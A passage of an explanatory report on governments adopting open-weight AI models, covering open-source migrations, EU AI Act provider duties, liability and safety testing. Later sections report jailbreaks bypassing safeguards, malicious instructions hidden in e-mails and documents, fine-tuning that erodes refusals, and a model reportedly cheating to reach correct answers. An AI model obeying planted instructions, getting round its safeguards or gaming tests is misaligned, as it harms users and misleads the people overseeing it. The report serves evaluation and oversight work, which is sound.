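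The state began with the programs people use and left the operating system until later. In October 2025 it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's mail software to open-source alternatives. By December it had converted almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration to LibreOffice. The government expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to make €9 million in one-off investments that year. Overall savings also depend on the costs of support, training and lost working time.

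Most of the remaining fifth still needed Microsoft Office for specialist applications, the same problem that kept Windows in use in Munich. The mail migration also caused disruption, including in the courts and police, and the digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, acknowledged mistakes. An opposition member of the state parliament disputed how many employees could work properly on the converted machines. The 80% figure doesn't measure this because it counts installations.

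Dataport, a public IT company owned by several German states, runs the workplace IT. It tests and distributes software and deals with most faults, while outside companies support some components. The plan began under a Green digital minister and continued when Schrödter, a Christian Democrat, took over in 2022. But the Greens stayed in the governing coalition, so the plan has yet to face a government that wants to reverse it.

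The table compares how the three administrations divided the work.

| Question | Munich | Gendarmerie | Schleswig-Holstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested releases? | it@M, with acceptance before rollout; test facilities were often poor | Central IT service | Dataport, with support companies |
| Who installed security updates? | it@M and departmental IT units; full rollouts took up to two and a half years | Central IT service, mostly using Ubuntu's fixes | Dataport |
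| Who handled failures? | it@M and departmental units, with disputes over responsibility | The force's own support staff | Dataport, with support companies |
| What happened when staff or political support left? | Knowledge was poorly documented; the council reversed the policy in 2017 | The project continued through several governments | The plan survived a change of minister, within a continuing CDU–Green partnership |

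### Changing reasons and missing results

Sarkar collected 22 decisions by European public bodies between 2005 and 2025 to move away from dominant software products. Ten of the 15 decisions up to 2018 cited cost, and the other five cited dependence on a vendor or on proprietary software. Of those 15, only Barcelona's 2016 plan also mentioned digital sovereignty. Of the seven decisions from 2020 onwards, all but Dortmund's mentioned it, and four still referred to cost in some form.

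The proposed remedies also changed. Earlier decisions mostly favoured open-source office software, while some later ones called for investment in European companies or state-owned products. Sarkar acknowledges that officials may also have applied the fashionable word "sovereignty" to old complaints about cost and lock-in. The change still makes the decisions harder to evaluate, because an auditor can check after five years whether a city saved money, but there is no agreed way to measure how much sovereignty it gained.

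Sarkar's study records what each public body announced, why, and what it planned to use instead, but not how many computers it moved, what it spent or whether it kept the new software. Sarkar leaves the question of success to future research but mentions three reversals: Munich, the police and tax administration of Lower Saxony, and Vienna.

These numbers can't give a failure rate. Sarkar chose cases for their variety and prominence, and Munich is prominent partly because its move failed after so much publicity. The information came from press reports and the websites of groups that want such moves to succeed, such as the Free Software Foundation Europe and The Document Foundation. These sources would probably miss a small town that quietly went back to Microsoft Office, as well as one that had used LibreOffice uneventfully for fifteen years.

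Linåker and Muto review studies of a wider set of public bodies, where projects commonly struggled because leaders had short time horizons, staff resisted change or the organisation lacked the skills to choose and adapt software. Long reliance on outsourcing and short-term consultants worsens the skills shortage, which affects small local authorities most. National laws that encourage open source without requiring it had little effect where local leaders weren't interested.

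The same review warns against assuming that volunteers will maintain software for free. A project needs an active community, and a public body may still need a support contract. Shared public open-source offices and maintenance funds are meant to provide some of this help. GendBuntu combines a capable central team with a large outside community that keeps producing fixes, so the government isn't doing everything itself.

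### How far the comparison with AI goes

Munich's organisational problems could easily recur with AI models. Suppose twelve ministries share a platform, and each builds its own instructions, document templates and automated checks around one version of a model. Before the platform team can install a newer version that better resists hidden commands in documents, each ministry has to check that its applications still work. The slowest ministry may keep everyone on the old version, as happened in Munich with LibreOffice.

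A central team with authority over versions, like the Gendarmerie's IT service, would help, as would fewer local modifications and a budget that continues after launch. The software used to serve a model is ordinary software, often open source, so the experience of testing and updating LiMux applies to it directly.

Correcting the model itself is different from correcting open-source software. If LibreOffice misplaces a table, a programmer can reproduce the fault, find the lines of code responsible and change them. Other programmers can read the change, test it and include it in the next release for everyone. Few people read most of this code, and widely used components have had serious flaws, such as Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor. But once somebody finds a fault, programmers can usually trace its cause in the code.

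If a tax agency's model keeps applying last year's filing deadline, there is no line in the weights that contains the deadline. The answer comes from billions of numbers acting together, which also contribute to many other answers. Researchers can trace some of this activity and can sometimes edit a single fact, but they can't find everything else the edit changed by reading the weights. Comparing the files before and after the edit shows which numbers differ, but very little about what the model will now do.

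The agency can also supply the correct deadline with each request, or block answers that contain the old one. It can fine-tune the model on corrected examples, but then it has to test for side effects, including damage to the safeguards. If it later adopts the developer's next model, it can't copy the correction across as it might copy a small change in code. It has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights and test them again.

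Outsiders can study an open-weight model's internal activity and test it in ways that a closed service may not allow, which helps them find faults and try out remedies. Advocates of open weights can therefore fairly argue that reading every line was never the main benefit of openness. But this access doesn't let an agency fix a model with anything like the precise, readable change that a programmer can make to LibreOffice.

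Agencies also get less outside help with open-weight models than with open-source software. Ubuntu's maintainers supply security updates for each long-term version for years, largely without changing how the rest of the system behaves. Open-weight developers more often publish a new model than update an old one. An agency that wants the improvement has to replace the whole model, and the new one may answer differently in areas where the old one worked well.

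Most governments could not produce a leading model by retraining from scratch. Meta reported about 31 million hours of graphics-processor time for the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the computing would cost more than $60 million, before salaries, data or failed experiments. Munich expected to pay roughly the same amount to move its entire administration to Windows 10. Newer models have since overtaken the Llama model. Switzerland's Apertus shows that public institutions can train a substantial model of their own, though not a leading one.

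In one respect, AI models are easier to adopt than LiMux was. An official can use a model to draft a letter and send it in whatever format the recipient needs, which largely avoids the document problems that did so much damage in Munich. Switching away from a model is easier for the same reason, provided the agency has kept its applications separate from any one model. A future council could therefore disband its own team and return to a vendor's AI service much faster than Munich returned to Windows.

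## Who is legally responsible when a government runs the model

Munich's it@M and the city's departments disputed who was responsible when software failed. For AI, the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, partly settles that question by assigning duties according to what an organisation does with an AI system. A ministry that runs an open-weight model can therefore acquire duties that would otherwise fall on a company. But the heaviest duties cover only certain uses and start in December 2027 at the earliest, and the Act has no rules on compensating people for harm.

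### Provider and deployer

The Act's two main roles are provider and deployer. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as a person or organization that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Public authorities can be either, whether or not payment is involved.

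The Act also distinguishes a model from a system. The weights of Gemma or Mistral Small are a general-purpose model. A system is a working tool that combines a model with serving software, instructions, filters and a user interface. Supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service, so an agency that downloads weights, builds an assistant around them and names it is normally the provider of that system. The agency is also the system's deployer once staff start using it. The developer is still the provider of the model.

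Under arrangement A, where a ministry uses a vendor's hosted service, the vendor is the provider and the ministry is only a deployer. Under arrangement B, where the ministry has a support contract, who counts as the provider depends on who built the system and whose name is on it. Under arrangement C, where the ministry runs open weights alone, it has both roles. A shared platform divides the roles between government bodies. In Austria, either BRZ or the Chancellery is probably the provider of GovGPT, and the other ministries are deployers.

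If a system is high-risk, its provider has most of the legal duties. Under Article 16, the provider must run a quality management system, keep documentation and logs, register the system and correct faults. Before the system goes into use, the provider must also check it against the Act's requirements, a step called a conformity assessment. For most public-sector uses, the provider may do this check itself.

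The deployer has lighter duties than the provider. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

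Some of these duties mean little when one agency has both roles, because it has to follow instructions it wrote and report problems to itself. In arrangement A, a dissatisfied ministry and a vendor worried about its reputation each have some reason to watch the other. That check disappears when the ministry is its own provider.

### High-risk uses and the new dates

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits, assessing asylum applications, selecting job applicants and helping judges interpret the law. Tax administration is mostly outside the list, and the Act's preamble states that systems tax authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement tools. So an assistant that summarises a taxpayer's objection and drafts the reply is probably not high-risk, even though a mistake could cost the taxpayer a lot of money. The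 same model would be high-risk if a welfare office used it to assess benefit claims.

Systems on the list are exempt if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. The provider must document its reasons before the system goes into use. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that the Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 to help providers, deployers and regulators with such classifications.

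The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

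The high-risk rules apply to systems already in service before the starting date only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A welfare office that launches a benefits tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives the office a reason to delay replacing an outdated model if the replacement would count as a significant change.

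Other parts of the Act already apply. Bans on certain practices have been in force since February 2025, and the duties of general-purpose model developers since August 2025. Since August 2026, providers of chatbots such as Austria's ida have had to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

An agency that buys a finished system starts as a deployer, but its role may change. The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out three ways a deployer, or anyone else, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

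| Route | What triggers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebranding | Putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system already in use or on the market; a contract can allocate the duties differently | A state education ministry gives a vendor's exam-marking system its own name |
| Substantial modification | A change that the original conformity assessment did not plan for, and that affects compliance or alters the purpose | An agency puts a model it has fine-tuned itself into a benefits tool it bought |
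| Changed purpose | Altering the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk | A welfare office sets up a general writing assistant to assess claims |

The last route is the easiest to take by accident because it doesn't require changing the weights. A ministry with access to GovGPT could write instructions for assessing benefit claims, connect the relevant files, and become the provider of a high-risk system, even while BRZ continued to run the servers. Austria's cabinet paper already makes ministries responsible for the design of applications they build themselves, so legal and administrative responsibility would at least both fall on the ministry.

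It is harder to tell when a modification is substantial. The test is whether the change affects compliance, and even a little fine-tuning could do that by making the system less accurate for some groups of claimants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, noted that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibilities pass along the supply chain.

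When responsibility passes to a new provider, the original provider must help it. Under the 2026 changes, this means handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Refusal can now lead to a fine. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Vendors have an incentive to include this exclusion in their terms, so a ministry planning such a use needs to check for it before buying.

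### What the open-source exemptions remove

The Act has separate exemptions for open-source systems and open-source models. The exemption for systems, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. A government assistant therefore gains little from it. Berlin's BärGPT, for example, has public code but falls outside the exemption because it is a chatbot.

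The exemption for general-purpose models matters more. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains that developers of qualifying models need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or supply documentation to those who build systems on the model. Developers outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. All qualifying developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

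To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free. A licence is disqualified if it limits commercial use or adds restrictions above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do at 700 million monthly users. Proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable. TNO's *Open and European language models* (2026) notes that "open source" has legal implications under the Act, so a ministry has to read the licence instead of relying on the developer's label.

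None of these exemptions covers models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks and protect the model against cyberattack, even if they publish the weights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, the model underlying R1, imply that its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. A strong open-weight model can therefore qualify for the exemptions unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk.

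The exemption makes it easier for developers to publish weights, as advocates of open models want. But a ministry that builds a high-risk system has to document the whole system, and the exemption removes the developer's duty to give the ministry the information it needs about the model.

Article 25 seems to support the opposite conclusion. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. The Commission's short summary of the article mentions the exception for "open-source tools" but not this exclusion, which could mislead a ministry using open weights. Read literally, the article may require a ministry in arrangement C to have an agreement with a developer that doesn't know the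 ministry is using its model. It is unclear whether uploading weights to a public website makes the developer a supplier in this sense.

A ministry can also become the provider of a model it has not changed. According to the European Commission, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from a model's distribution and use, whoever builds the model into a system there becomes its provider. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold rights to its multimodal models from individuals and companies based in the EU, but let end users there use products that contain them. It is debatable whether that exclusion is clear enough and how it affects a ministry. A ministry could avoid the problem by choosing another model.

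### The one-third rule

A ministry that fine-tunes a model may become the provider of the modified model as well as of the system. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

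If the ministry cannot find out or estimate the original figure, a fixed value replaces it. This value is a third of 10²⁵ calculations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens, which are the pieces of words that the model reads. The 6 is roughly two calculations per weight to process each token, plus four to work out how the weight should change. Suppose a developer trained a model with 24 billion weights, the size Berlin uses, on 8 trillion tokens. A tax office then fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens of its own letters, perhaps 75 million words.

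| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 24 billion × 8 trillion | 1.15 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third line | 1.15 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | 3.8 × 10²³ |
| The tax office's fine-tuning | 6 × 24 billion × 100 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 27,000, and even of the lower fixed value by a factor of 2,300. Because fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, the office would have to train on about 2.7 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, far more text than any tax authority has.

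Much larger projects also stay below the threshold. INSAIT made its Bulgarian model by further training Google's Gemma 2 on about 100 billion tokens. Google had trained the 27-billion-parameter version on 13 trillion, so Bulgaria's national model used less than a fortieth of the computing needed to reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

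The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the change matters for safety. Even light fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, yet it leaves the ministry with no duties as a model provider. The word "indicative" in the guidelines gives the Commission some room to treat a small but dangerous modification differently, but a ministry would reasonably conclude from them that it had no provider duties.

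The Commission's high threshold is still defensible, because without it every office that fine-tuned a model on its letters would need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. A lower threshold would also add little safety work. If the model posed no systemic risk, the office's duties as a new provider would cover only its modification and consist mainly of documentation. The office wouldn't have to test whether the model still refuses requests it should refuse.

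The rules for high-risk systems would do more, since they cover the whole system regardless of how much computing the ministry used. But the tax office's assistant probably isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require safety testing of either the model or the whole system. The office would need another reason to test it, such as the risk of having to pay for its mistakes.

### Who pays for harm

Developers usually try to disclaim legal responsibility in the model's licence. Mistral published Small 3.2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences provide the model "as is", without any warranty, and exclude the developer's liability for damages, though Apache's does so only as far as the law allows. A ministry therefore has no promise of quality to enforce if the model gives wrong answers.

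Apache 2.0 allows a company that redistributes the model to offer support or a warranty for a fee, on its own behalf. A support company in arrangement B can therefore accept some of the liability the developer refused. The ministry has to negotiate this, and a small company's warranty is worth only as much as its assets or insurance.

A licence doesn't bind a citizen who never agreed to it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives injured people a direct claim against manufacturers, and it will apply to products supplied after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers have to pay for damage caused by a defect even if they weren't negligent, and they can't use a contract to escape this liability to the injured person.

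The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity. Uploading software to a public repository does not by itself count as commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds the software into a commercial product, anyone injured by a defect in it can claim from the manufacturer but not from the software's developer. Suppose a company builds the Swiss model Apertus into a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and sells the program to public hospitals. If a defect in the model delays a patient's treatment and causes injury, the company would be liable, even though it did not train the model.

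The position of companies such as Mistral and Google is less clear. They charge nothing for the weights, but may publish them to attract customers to their paid services. Under the directive, supplying a product for money or, in most cases, for personal data is commercial. The directive doesn't settle whether giving away one product to sell another also counts as commercial, so courts will probably have to decide.

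A ministry that builds its own system could be a manufacturer too, but only if it supplies or uses the system in the course of a commercial activity. Collecting taxes is unlikely to count as one. The directive is also limited to death, injury, property damage and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as money a taxpayer loses because an official relied on a faulty draft.

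That taxpayer has to turn to national law. Under Austria's Official Liability Act, for example, the state pays for damage that its officials unlawfully and culpably cause while carrying out the law, but not for damage that the injured person could have prevented by appealing. An official who signed the draft without reading the objection would be plainly at fault. If the official read everything carefully but missed an error that testing would have revealed, the taxpayer would have to argue that the agency should have tested the model, which is harder when no law specifically required testing. The Commission proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

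### The rules in the United States and China

US federal rules are more direct about testing. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, makes each agency responsible for the AI it uses, whether it buys a service or builds a system from downloaded weights. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Because this definition depends on a decision's effects rather than on a list of sectors, it could cover a tax tool that the EU's list leaves out.

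Before using such a system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects its expected use and assess its likely impact. It then has to monitor the system and offer people a way to contest decisions. If the agency can't examine the model directly, it may test by sending queries to the service or by giving test data to the vendor to run. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

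US buying rules, by contrast, depend on having a vendor. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, directs agencies to include terms on monitoring, data use and switching suppliers in their contracts. In December 2025, OMB added requirements on truthfulness and political neutrality for language models, under a presidential order. If a vendor breaks these terms and loses the contract, the order makes it pay for removing the system. An agency that downloads free weights has no contract to put such terms in and no vendor to charge.

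Americans harmed by a federal agency's mistake can sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence much as a private employer would be. But the law excludes claims over the assessment or collection of taxes, so a taxpayer would have to contest the tax itself. It also excludes claims over policy choices, which might include the decision to adopt a particular model.

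In October 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration and its state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued guidance on large models in government. Under the guidance, models play a supporting role, and departments are responsible for managing the models' safety and checking their output. Counties and the levels of government below them should, in principle, reuse the computing power and models of higher levels instead of building their own. This would concentrate testing in fewer places, which is sensible after local governments rushed to install DeepSeek in early 2025.

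China's 2023 rules on generative AI also apply when a government department offers a chatbot to the public, but not when only its own staff use the tool. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register with the authorities. Özcan and colleagues note that the rules apply equally to open and closed models, and focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on tests for unexpected behaviour. A model could therefore meet the content requirements and still make mistakes in government work, such as misreading a benefit claim.

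Under China's State Compensation Law, a government body that unlawfully infringes a person's rights must pay compensation in the kinds of cases the law lists. The body must then recover some or all of the money from any employee who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. An official who approves a model's draft without reading it could therefore have to pay for the mistake personally, while the developer of a freely downloaded model would normally pay nothing.

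## Who tests the model before and during use

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a tax office to test an AI assistant that drafts replies to taxpayers, as long as the assistant isn't high-risk. The office still needs to know how often the drafts are wrong, and whether hidden text in a document can manipulate them. Developers, security companies and government institutes already test the best-known open-weight models, sometimes thoroughly. But they test the weights as published, and the office may be running a compressed or fine-tuned version connected to its own files.

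### Five rounds of testing

Testing can take place at five points between training and daily use. The table shows who can do it under each arrangement.

| Round | What testers need | A: closed model, vendor's service | B: open weights, support contract | C: open weights, government alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Weights, training data, unfinished versions | Vendor | Developer | Developer |
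| Independent tests of the model | Weights and hardware, or access through a service | Outsiders, mostly on the vendor's terms | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware |
| Tests of the adapted model | The adapted weights, and the original for comparison | Vendor, or ministry through the service | Support company or agency | Agency |
| Tests of the whole system | Real documents, tools, permissions and staff | Ministry | Agency, with the support company | Agency |
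| Repeat tests after each change | Earlier questions and results, and notice of the change | Vendor for the model, ministry for its own task | Support company and agency | Agency |

Independent testers of a closed model depend on the vendor's cooperation. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department renegotiated a deal with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that lets CAISI, the US testing body, evaluate their models (Defense One, 2026). Even with access, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not fully check the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI found a way round the safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

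When a model's weights are published, testers need no permission and can repeat a test as often as they like. They do need computing power, and even the US government had to look outside for it. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes a search for companies that could run open-weight models for CAISI.

Repeat testing is where self-hosting has a clear advantage, because the agency can finish testing a new version before any official uses it.

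### What developers test and publish

Open-weight developers vary widely in how much safety testing they report. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight series without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral, whose models Austria and Berlin use, had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further testing of dangerous capabilities. In August 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that someone else might do with the weights. They reported that these versions still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3.

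CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer Z.AI reported no results for hacking ability, safeguards, or resistance to hidden instructions when it released the model in June 2026. Two months later, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected partners access first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

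An agency that downloads GLM-5.3 has to supply its own screening and monitoring, and the model's trained refusals seem to be weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the security company Irregular also found that the released weights refused none of its 13 simulated attack scenarios (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

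Developers' claims about their models' capabilities also need checking. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished. A developer can choose tests that favor its model, and a model may have been trained on published test questions. Either would explain why V4 Pro did better on DeepSeek's tests.

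Two developers of closed models let outside evaluators inspect them more closely in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

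These assessors can learn things that a download doesn't include, such as how the company works and what it has not released. However, the company chooses them and sets the terms. Anyone can examine the finished GLM-5.3 without asking Z.AI, but the weights don't show which tests Z.AI ran and decided not to publish. A government would ideally have both kinds of access.

### CAISI and the charge of trade policy

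CAISI has published the most detailed government tests of Chinese open-weight models. Its first large report, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, so the results apply to the models and not to DeepSeek's online service.

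The differences were large. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these figures:

- With a common jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request to get round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- Software agents built on that model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material.
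- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks.

In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford called the report a "hit piece" and correctly said that it contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in the models. Lutnick's conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. A model that is easy to jailbreak is a poor choice for a public chatbot whichever country it comes from.

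CAISI's choice of which models to test is political, which is another reason to be suspicious of its evaluations. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models in particular. The US government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its official description includes helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The results look less political, because later reports include findings that don't help American vendors. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American model. In May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for the comparison.

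The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 is also mixed. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on cloud servers it controlled, and first reproduced some of Z.AI's published results to check that it had set the model up properly. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

In a test that closely resembles the tax official's problem, CAISI set GLM-5.2 to work in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in e-mails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. The model also resisted attacks that an automated system tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American closed models. Its refusals were less consistent. It turned down most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks in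 which CAISI asked it to write working attack code without saying that the purpose was criminal.

CAISI ran these comparisons with the American vendors' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's own servers. This setup is about right for a ministry choosing between A and C, since the filters come with the service under A but not under C. Someone who wants to know which developer trained its model better might object to it.

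### One model, four scores

In its newest assessment of a Chinese open-weight model, published on 17 September 2026, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute then tested the model and at first got a very different result.

Both used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. The model tries to write code that exploits each flaw and earns up to 16 points depending on how much control its code achieves. In the first Japanese run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, well below its predecessor's 2.80. The testers read the logs and found that the model had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the software that passes tasks and results to the model, mostly affecting whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and ran the test again.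 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives the resulting scores alongside other testers' scores.

| Tester | Set-up | GLM-5.3's average, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first run | One try per task | 0.61 |
| Japan's institute, second run | One try per task, corrected settings | 8.34 |
| Z.AI | Developer's own test | About 8.70 |
| CAISI | Best of three tries per task | About 9.8 |

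The Japanese testers realized the first figure was wrong because the new model scored below the old one, which made no sense, and because they knew how to read the logs. A less careful team might have published the figure and falsely reassured everybody. An agency testing an assistant on its own could also get a score that is too high or too low, and would often have no earlier score to compare it with. The test mainly needed people who could tell that the first result was wrong, since the second run cost only about $680 in estimated usage fees for all 41 tasks.

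The UK's institute, AISI, also tests open-weight models. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking, and tested both on short tasks that each need a specific skill and on long attacks in simulated networks. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) ran the model on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Because of how the model was hosted, the testers could run only some of their usual tests, a limit that no longer applies once they can download the weights.

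Smaller states can contribute by testing what the larger institutes tend to neglect. In 2025, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led teams from several countries in testing two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models' safety behaviour varied between languages. CAISI found a similar effect in Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, which censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. A Bulgarian tax office can't assume that a model that refuses a request in English will also refuse it in Bulgarian, which was not among the ten languages in the Singapore exercise.

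There is little evidence so far that such results decide which model a government runs. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices or agencies in early 2025, months before CAISI's report. Austria's cabinet paper gives reasons to do with data, cost and European origin. The most direct link between testing and model choice is in the United States, where NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI through USAi, a shared government service. The agreement doesn't show that a test has changed a purchasing decision.

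### What fine-tuning and compression do to a tested model

If a tax office fine-tunes a model on old letters after an institute has thoroughly tested it, the office can no longer rely on all of the institute's results. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary, benign instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after the fine-tuning and counted its harmful answers.

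| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion weights (open) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service) | 5.5% | 31.8% |

Both models are old, and the exact figures won't carry over to a current one. Fine-tuning damaged the closed model too, so openness as such is not the cause. With the closed model, OpenAI could test a customer's fine-tuned version and put a filter in front of it, while an agency in arrangement C has to do both itself. In the same experiments, mixing examples of proper refusals into the training material reduced the damage but did not remove it.

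Losing some of a model's trained refusals during fine-tuning could matter even to a tax office, whose staff are unlikely to ask for help with a weapon. The model may also have become less cautious in general, for instance about disclosing one taxpayer's details in a letter to another. That is a guess, but the office could check it easily by giving the model the same few hundred prompts before and after fine-tuning.

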